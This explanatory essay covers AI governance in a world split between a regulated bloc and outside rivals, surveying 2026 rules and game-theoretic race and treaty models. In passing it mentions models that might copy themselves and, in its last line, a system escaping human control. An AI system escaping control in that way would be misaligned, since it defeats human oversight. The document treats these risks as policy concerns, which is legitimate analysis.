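# AI development in a world split between a regulated bloc and unregulated rivals

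## What the split is and who stands on which side

Rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ between countries and companies, and no single set of rules binds every developer able to build it. Countries or companies that have accepted common safety rules for AI development form a regulated bloc. Outsiders are capable developers or states that those rules do not bind, even if they have rules of their own. The split matters because safety work takes time, and a rival that skips it can use that time to catch up.

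A one-time delay shortens a bloc's lead by a fixed amount, while slower research keeps shortening it for as long as the slowdown lasts. People often confuse these two effects. In an example with invented numbers, a bloc is six months ahead of its only serious rival, meaning that the rival needs six months to reach the point where the bloc stands today. If the bloc spends two months testing each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and its researchers carry on with the next model in the meantime, the lead in released models falls to four months and stays there. If the rules slow research itself by a quarter, the bloc makes nine months' worth of progress in a year while the rival makes twelve, and the lead is gone after two years.

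A government that fears being overtaken may also loosen its rules, or never adopt them, even where they would have caused little delay. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, although France had proposed such rules some eighteen months earlier. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, connects the reversal with the rise of Mistral, a French AI company founded in between. One of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The three governments argued for self-regulation so that European companies could compete globally. Presumably they had American competitors in mind at least as much as Chinese ones. The episode also shows why the argument from competition needs checking each time someone makes it, since companies that would bear the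 cost of a rule have a strong incentive to make that argument.

### Terms of the competition

How quickly an outsider closes the gap depends partly on what it can get from the bloc. One scarce input is compute, the computing power that developers need to train, study and run AI models. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes a great deal of it. OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single future training run could require $100 billion in capital, according to Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. A state can restrict another's compute most directly through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad.

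Other transfers need no shipment. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a company that sells access to its best model gives rivals outputs they can train on. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, would change how much a lead or a delay matters. In the invented case, both sides moved at a steady speed. But if better models speed up research, a six-month lead may widen without further effort, and a two-month delay at the wrong moment may put a developer much more than two months behind. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that researchers increasingly find their models helping them build better ones faster, and that some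 see the beginnings of recursive self-improvement.

### Between countries, between companies, between paper and practice

The familiar split is between countries, with the United States or "the West" on one side and China on the other, but companies in the same country can divide in the same way. When six companies signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’* (2026). Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that if one major developer defects from an industry consensus, almost as much risk remains as before. A domestic holdout is still the easier problem, because a government can bind it by statute, which it cannot do to a foreign laboratory that neither sells in that government's country nor depends on suppliers there.

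Which side a country is on also depends on whether it enforces its rules. Chatham House puts the money allocated to implementing and enforcing the EU's AI Act at €1 billion, against an industry estimate of $527 billion in worldwide capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. The comparison is crude because a regulator doesn't have to match the spending of the companies it regulates, but it does need enough computing power and skilled staff to run its own tests. According to Chatham House, most agencies lack both and rely on what developers choose to report. A country with a strict law but no inspectors belongs to the regulated bloc in name only, and its companies develop AI as fast as those outside the bloc. A voluntary commitment checked by a competent outside auditor may slow a company more than a law that nobody enforces.

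### The rules in December 2026

| Rule or pledge | Whom it covers | Force | Point at which it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers selling in the EU, wherever based | Law | Mainly placing a model on the market |
| China's generative AI measures | Services open to the public in mainland China | Law | Public release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six US companies | Voluntary | Training and deployment |
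| US pre-release access | Companies that agree to it | Voluntary under the June 2026 order | Before release |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | Voluntary | Testing and incident alerts |

The European Union has the most far-reaching statute. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act as adopted imposes these duties from August 2025 and, from August 2026, lets the European Commission fine developers who break them. The duties also apply to American and Chinese companies for models they offer in Europe. A company that keeps a model for its own research outside Europe largely escapes them.

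A code of practice for general-purpose models accompanies the Act. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow it, but Chatham House describes it as contested, non-binding and exposed to geopolitical pressure. The institute also finds that the "Brussels effect", the tendency of other countries to copy European standards, has yet to appear in AI. One reason it gives is that Europe has few frontier companies of its own, so its regulators can be accused of making rules for an industry in which they have no stake.

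China also regulates AI, so the phrase "unregulated rivals" is misleading. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers of public-facing services that can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also govern what the services may generate, including political content. They do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China. Chinese law therefore delays public chatbots more than research, and it focuses mainly on content and social control. Foreign governments have few ways to check how it works in practice. Chatham House judges that Beijing cannot accept verification that would give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes.

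The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments at the federal level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX, have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor checks it too, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The signatories left open the possibility that Congress might later turn the measures into law. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*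 (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the White House's wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is that companies "will aim to" have them meet by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company can meet every deadline before any auditor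 has reached a conclusion about any model.

The task force has a mixed brief. One of its purposes is to limit regulation, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle. But when it began work in October, it told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

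Separately from the accord, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models before release with a centre in the Commerce Department that tests them for capabilities and security, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 then provided for a voluntary review window of up to 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The detailed framework behind the order was confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A rival deciding whether to accept limits of its own cannot take American companies' restraint into account if secrecy hides it.

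Binding American rules come mostly from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI legislation, listed the proposal in July as not yet enacted.

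The newest instrument is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord, Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call.

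No regulated bloc exists today, if the term strictly means a group of leading developers under common, enforceable safety rules. The European Union has the broadest law but few frontier developers. The United States has the most advanced developers and relies largely on their promises. China, its main competitor, has binding rules, but they mostly address other dangers. The terms "regulated bloc" and "unregulated rivals" are still useful for reasoning about what would happen if such a bloc formed, but they are misleading as a description of the West and China today.

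Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that the two-sided picture hides a good deal of agreement. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. They expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines but found them converging on accountability, data protection, security cooperation and help for workers, though by different methods. This is good evidence that governments with different rules for the use of AI can coexist. It is weaker evidence about the race to build frontier models, because none of these shared priorities requires anyone to develop a model more slowly. The principles that all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed earlier in 2026 are also weaker evidence about that race, because they are non-binding and favour light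 regulation.

Positions also shift over time. In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct for advanced AI that dealt heavily with risk, including tests for models that might copy themselves. Kraus notes that the G7 leaders' statement on AI two years later does not contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes the change mainly to the new US administration, but also to industry pressure, AI's commercial success and competition with China. Fear of outside rivals is thus one cause among several, and the French reversal, which came before Trump's re-election, suggests that this fear can change a government's position without US encouragement.

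### How governments answered the calls to slow down

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to pace frontier development, which means deliberately keeping it below its maximum speed without halting it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar views, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace development. These industry leaders were in effect offering to form the core of a regulated bloc, but neither of the two governments that mattered most took up the offer.

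Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, responded within days that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said "No company will actually slow down" and thinks that each wants the others to slow down while it continues. The state newspaper chose which experts to quote, but their suspicion has some basis, because Amodei had combined the call for pacing with calls for tighter chip export controls and for action against distillation by Chinese laboratories. An American reader may see these measures as the conditions that make slowing down safe, but to Beijing the whole package looks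 like a request to stay behind the United States permanently.

Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, expects that China's position could change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Under this forecast, China's willingness to join would depend on how dangerous its models turn out to be, which negotiators can't know in advance.

American officials, by contrast, emphasized competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China and that companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they build, but also stressed staying ahead of China. Johnson's objection applies more to a moratorium than to the proposal to pace development. A long enough halt would give up the whole lead, whereas the effect of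 pacing depends on how much the leaders slow down, for how long, and whether outsiders can keep advancing without them. Amodei acknowledged the difficulty, telling CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

Ten days after Beijing's reply, Trump received the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), both governments confirmed the arrangement in their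 own statements. The report found no major breakthrough. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

An incident channel may keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It doesn't limit the training, testing or release of any model, so both countries still have the same reasons to move fast. The summit also had one domestic result, the White House accord. Stan recounts that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly pitched it at the state dinner for Xi and then drafted it. Trump signed it with the six companies the following week. By 2 October he had rejected appeals to extend cooperation on AI safety to Beijing, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

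## Models of races in which safety costs speed

Amodei described the dilemma of a careful developer whose rivals will not slow down. Researchers have studied it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their models, precautions slow a developer down, and whoever finishes first gains something the others miss. The models' results differ on what happens when rules bind only one side. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who suffers if the winner was careless and how bad it is to come second.

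### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers have extended and criticized. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

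Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. It then succeeds with a probability just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays when

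s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, because a higher level would let the rival win and a lower one would add risk without any benefit. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. A leader that chose 0.8 at this enmity would lose, because the rival could win with a safety level of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.6, the rival expects 0.3 either way, so it gains nothing by undercutting the leader's safety.

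Armstrong and colleagues let every team choose its own level of safety, but their equations also cover a leader that must meet a legal minimum when its rival does not have to. The table keeps the lead at 0.3.

| Minimum safety required of the leader | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader wins, 70% risk of disaster | Leader wins, 40% |
| 0.5 | Rival wins, 80% | Leader wins, 40% |
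| 0.8 | Rival wins, 50% | Rival wins, 50% |
| 1 | Rival wins, 30% | Rival wins, 30% |

A minimum safety level at or below Δ/e changes nothing, because the leader would have taken that much care anyway. A somewhat stricter minimum is the worst case, since the leader loses the race to a rival that took even fewer precautions than the leader would have taken without the rule. But a very strict minimum can make disaster less likely than no rule at all. It slows the leader so much that the rival can win by cutting only a few precautions, and the rival keeps the rest because, in this model, it gains nothing from winning by a wide margin.

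The leader would still object, because at half enmity and complete safety its expected payoff drops from 0.6 to 0.35, even though the risk of disaster falls. A real outsider might also use the slack to increase its lead, which the model does not allow.

### Knowing where the rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, including their own. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows its own capability or the other's. If each knows only its own, the paper's formulas give a one-in-three risk of disaster. If each knows both, the risk is about 42%.

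A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners if they are close in capability, so public knowledge generally raises the risk. It can lower the risk when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability, 67% when capabilities are public, and 50% when neither team knows any capabilities.

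This finding depends heavily on the assumption that even the smallest lead settles the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces it with a contest in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. States that learn there is a wide gap between them then compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety to win. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead nearly decides the outcome. That condition seems hard to meet in AI, where progress can come from more computing power or from better algorithms, and nobody knows in advance which efforts will succeed.

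Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's technology can do harm. The race becomes more dangerous as the overall risk depends more on the losers' precautions, because losers tend to be weaker competitors, which cut more corners, and each side has a reason to rely on others' precautions. A regulated bloc that stays ahead therefore still faces danger from a system that an outsider built carelessly.

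### Rivals that gamble from behind

In those models each competitor chooses its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over time. Each state's knowledge of a technology grows by chance from one period to the next. Each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

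In this model, a close race is often the most dangerous kind if the states are only moderately hostile or the one behind is too weak to win by gambling, because the laggard then waits to deploy until it has caught up. But a hostile laggard with fairly effective technology may be able to win only by cutting corners, and so may deploy at once, before it understands what it has built. Catching up would reduce that risk, because the laggard could then get the same performance from a version it understood better.

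Making a technology safer can also raise the total risk of disaster. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys the technology's most powerful version. Below about 17%, both states always deploy that version. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold off, and above 20% the leader can too. Cutting the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to always deploy the most powerful version, which could raise the total risk. This happens even when the two states coordinate as well as they can, since the example counts only the least risky stable outcome at each level of danger. Once the danger per deployment is already low, further safety improvements do reduce the total risk.

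A rule that made only the leader wait would give the leader more time to master the technology safely and the laggard more time to catch up. That trade may suit the leader if it expects a tied rival to be careful. In the low-enmity example, leaders choose to wait for this reason without any rule. A hostile laggard would use the extra time to gamble. Leaders in the model sometimes take more risk themselves to end the race before a laggard causes a disaster, and a binding rule would prevent this.

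### When a safety rule helps

A rule can also do more harm than good, even if everyone obeys it. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) distinguished when a group of developers does better if all of them are careful from when careful conduct spreads without a regulator. In their model, which uses evolutionary game theory, developers copy whichever strategy earns more. A careless team moves faster, by a factor v, but has a probability p of losing its gains in an accident.

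In a short race for a large prize, suppose that skipping precautions makes a team v times as fast but carries a probability p of an accident that loses it the prize. Two careless teams then do better than two careful ones as long as v(1 − p) is greater than 1. If v is 1.5, this holds for accident risks below 33%. Above that level, the teams would earn more if all were careful. But a careless team that races a careful one takes the whole prize unless it has an accident, so imitation still favours carelessness until p reaches 1 − 1/(3v), or about 78% here. Regulation improves the outcome when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, regulated teams lose more by slowing down than they gain by avoiding accidents, and above 78%, careless teams have accidents so often that others stop copying them.

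These thresholds reflect only the teams' gains and losses. A 20% chance of an accident that harms millions of bystanders would warrant a rule, regardless of how the rule affected the teams' profits.

A lone careful team does badly here because in a short race it gets none of the prize against a careless rival. It avoids the harm from accidents if they hurt only the team that causes them, but if they hurt everyone, it loses the race and is still exposed. Requiring a few teams to be careful therefore does little to make the rest more careful until accidents become frequent enough to change which behaviour the others copy.

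### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think restraint is too risky for a government often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A stag hunt has the same two choices, but each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Hunters who trust one another catch a stag together, while a hunter who expects the others to leave goes after a rabbit instead. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

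In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that the race can be either game. In their model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The first to succeed receives A and the other B. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

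A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected rewards and pays c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from jumping ahead is 2, and the expected payoffs are:

| Choices | If c = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | If c = 3 (stag hunt) |
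|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |

If its rival accelerates, a country that holds back lowers its own payoff by 2 in both games, from 5 to 3 in one and from 3 to 1 in the other. In the RAND model, then, a country should never slow down alone against a rival that races, however dangerous the race. The larger risk does change whether an agreement can last. At c = 3, neither country wants to break a pact that it trusts the other to keep, while at c = 1 both do.

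With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is above 2/c. This threshold is two-thirds when c is 3 and one-third when c is 6. Inspections directly raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back, and a shared belief that the danger is serious lowers the confidence each side needs.

One-sided restraint does badly partly because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the full loss c as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful country finishes first. If disaster came only from an accelerated winner, a country that held back would remove the danger in the quarter of cases where it still won. In the example, it would then do better by slowing down alone once c rose above 8. Whether a reckless outsider is dangerous only if it wins therefore matters to a bloc that thinks it can keep its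 lead while taking more care.

It matters just as much whether an unsafe winner harms everyone or only itself. If the cost fell only on a country that accelerated and won, holding back would be the better choice at c = 5 in the same example, whatever the rival did, because the other country's accident would not harm a careful country. When the harm is shared, a country cannot protect itself by holding back while the other races. Shared harm also gives each country a selfish reason to want the other to hold back.

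The worse it is to come second, the more tempting it is to defect. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country in second place still benefits from the technology. If it lost 10 instead of gaining 2, the gain from jumping ahead would rise from 2 to 5, and the stag hunt at c = 3 would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that agree about the risk of disaster will therefore see different games if one expects a rival's AGI to spread through trade and the other expects permanent subjection.

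A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a different conclusion about second place because it compares racing with a complete pause. If both sides pause, both get zero. If one side builds alone, it has a chance q of losing control of its AI, in which case it loses D, and otherwise it gains W. Building alone therefore beats a mutual pause only if q is below W/(W + D). Someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good should refuse to break a pause once q passes 10%. The formula leaves out the loss from coming second because nobody comes second under a mutual pause. In the RAND model, AGI arrives whatever happens, so somebody always comes second. Most safety rules aim to make development more careful rather than to stop it, so the RAND comparison fits them better.

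The same formula explains much of the public disagreement. Hunter Ash, whom the post quotes, holds that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That follows if the gain from winning is at least as large as the loss from disaster, and one reader of the post pointed out that it could be on some views of the future. The two sides may agree on the mathematics and the odds of losing control, and disagree only about how much winning is worth.

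Neither calculation favors a one-sided pause. In the LessWrong model, too, a side that expects its rival to build does better by building, as long as some chance of keeping control remains. But the post assumes that q is the same whether one side builds or both do. A rival with no competitor might take more care, and a one-sided pause could then lower the risk enough to be worth the loss.

### Rivals that respond to restraint

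*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) can address whether a rival would take that extra care, because each firm in its model chooses how much of its limited resources to put into safety rather than speed. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes catastrophe more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster also rises with more teams, from two thirds with two to five sixths with five, when capabilities are public and range from 0 to 1 and there is full enmity between teams.

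Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative for each of them. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win, Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. On this view, an executive can warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep building without contradiction, because a common rule would relieve a pressure that no firm can escape alone.

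Their answer about one-sided limits is more hopeful than RAND's. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, because a firm in less danger of losing later has less reason to skimp on safety now. They may all end up better off. A statute that a company cannot escape would be more credible than a voluntary pledge, such as those in the White House accord. The effect also depends on competitors fearing a catastrophe themselves, since an outsider that sees no risk would use the extra time only to get further ahead.

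Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also warn about restricting inputs such as compute. In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can invest in both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Limits on compute could therefore lower the risk when many developers are racing but raise it when there are only two or three.

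*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment and observe each other throughout. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than AI development at full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

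If the risk from racing is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. Pacing here means developing AI at the speed of safety research. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research favours pacing, but firms can still race even when safety research moves almost as quickly as AI development.

For the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh calculate what happens to a leader that slows down alone. The leader starts slightly ahead, keeps to the safe speed until its rival catches up, and then races, while the rival races throughout. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 on their scale, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make a profit-seeking firm refuse to slow down. At a high enough risk, however, a leader gains from a brief slowdown even against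 a rival that never slows.

The slowdown gains a fixed amount of time, equal to the lead divided by the difference in speed. In that example, a lead of 0.1 and a speed difference of one half give 0.2 units of time. The rival then takes the lead, and since the danger depends only on the more capable firm, further restraint by the former leader no longer lowers it. A permanent rule that bound the leader alone would postpone the danger by only that interval, unless the rival changed course or safety research sped up in the meantime.

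Secrecy also has a different effect here than in the 2013 model. If a firm can see its rival's progress only when products reach the market, the rival can build a hidden lead, and in the middle range pacing breaks down if the delay is long enough. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use what they learn about each other only to undercut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can deter a breach because they can respond by racing, but they need information about each other to do so. Their result is more relevant to a bloc that hopes outsiders will reciprocate.

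Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes delay launching a risky product to learn from a rival's experience. A regulated bloc could likewise learn from outsiders' accidents, if those accidents were small enough to survive. In the same model, firms launch prematurely when being first brings large gains, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are.

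### What the models cannot show

None of these models can show which game the United States and China are playing now, because nobody can directly observe enmity, the value of winning or the probability of disaster, and modest changes in any of them can change the answer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates the pressure to race by splitting it into impatience, the harm that one developer's speed does to others, and the contest for the prize. Its estimates still depend on the assumed course of AI development to which it fits the model. A capability lead of 0.3 also can't be converted into months without measurements of real systems.

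These models assume that safety slows development. Abraham and colleagues concede that faster development might lose time by causing minor accidents and provoking a public backlash. Precautions that made a product more reliable could also speed up its adoption. A model that starts by subtracting safety from capability rules out cases in which the two go together.

For a split world, the models' most serious flaw may be their assumption that rivals progress independently. In Armstrong's model capability is fixed, and in Fudenberg and Koh's a firm advances only through its own work. But an outsider may also train on a leader's outputs, download its open-weight models or hire its staff. If much of the outsider's progress comes from these sources, slowing the leader also slows the outsider, and one-sided restraint reduces the leader's advantage less than any of the models imply.

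These models also treat each side as a single decision-maker with fixed membership, so separate models are needed to study who would join a bloc. How real laboratories behave is an empirical question. Even when every parameter is known, a stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and the mathematics does not determine which one the players will reach.

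## Models of who joins a safety agreement

Most economic research on which countries join international agreements is about environmental treaties. These share the main difficulty of AI agreements, which is that no world government can make a country join, and a country that stays out still benefits from the others' efforts.

An agreement can last without outside enforcement if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) calculates how many countries such an agreement can include.

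One model has ten equal countries. Each country that restrains itself loses 1, and its restraint gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. No country would do this alone, but if all ten did, each would gain 3 and lose 1. Countries first decide whether to join the agreement, and the members then decide together whether restraint is worth it for them.

Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that joins the agreement loses 1 through restraint but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. Three members would each gain 0.9 and lose 1, so they would not go ahead. Four members would each gain 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2. If one of the four left, the other three would give up restraint, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.2. A fifth country gets 1.2 by staying out and would get only 0.5 (1.5 minus 1) by joining. The stable size is therefore four, the smallest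 whole number above the loss divided by the benefit (1/0.3, or about 3.3). Each of the six outsiders gets 1.2, six times as much as a member.

Changing the benefit changes the size of the agreement:

| Benefit to each country from one country's restraint | Stable number of members | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
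| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

Barrett concludes that all countries join only when there is little to gain. When restraint is very valuable, a few countries will restrain themselves without the others, and the rest can rely on them.

Letting members choose how much to do makes matters worse. In a standard version of the model in Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024), at most three countries join, whatever the costs and benefits. Each member of a larger coalition has to do more, so the saving from leaving grows faster than the loss when the others cut back in response. Real treaties often have far more members. One possible reason, among several that Harstad discusses, is that members look ahead. A coalition of five can hold if each member expects that its departure would leave an unstable group of four, which would then shrink to three.

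These results are less discouraging for AI than for the climate because few countries can build frontier models. In Barrett's model, two countries that both gain from mutual restraint can always sustain it, because neither can leave and still benefit from someone else's restraint. But the model assumes that every country can see what the others do, so the threat that keeps members from leaving also keeps them from cheating. In practice, a country can hide a training run more easily than its withdrawal from a treaty. Harstad points out that a country that cheats benefits from the others' restraint until they notice, so compliance can be harder to secure than membership.

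### When outsiders gain power

A country that stays out of an AI agreement benefits from the members' restraint without contributing, as it would with a climate treaty, but it may also overtake the members and use its lead against them. The example can include this by having each outsider take a fixed amount from each member, with the benefit of restraint still at 0.3.

| Amount each outsider takes from each member | Stable number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
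|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | (none) |

Small agreements stop being worthwhile because the members lose too much to the countries outside. When each outsider takes 2, even nine members would lose by restraining themselves while the tenth did not. An agreement of all ten is stable because each country knows that leaving would end it. But if one country refuses to join on any terms, the other nine have no agreement worth making. A bloc facing a single powerful rival is probably closer to this case than to the climate case.

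The benefits of restraint may also depend on every country taking part. Cuts in emissions add up, so four countries' cuts do some good whatever the other six do. With AI, one reckless developer might cause the catastrophe that the others held back to avoid. If the ten countries each gain 3 only when all of them restrain themselves, none wants to free-ride, because leaving saves 1 and loses 3. The difficulty is then trusting the others to comply, as in a stag hunt. A country should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will do so is more than one in three. If the nine decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be at least 89% likely to comply.

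The right model depends on the danger. Harm from ordinary accidents and misuse adds up across many companies, much as emissions do, so a partial bloc would reduce it. But one careless developer would be enough to produce a system that escaped human control.

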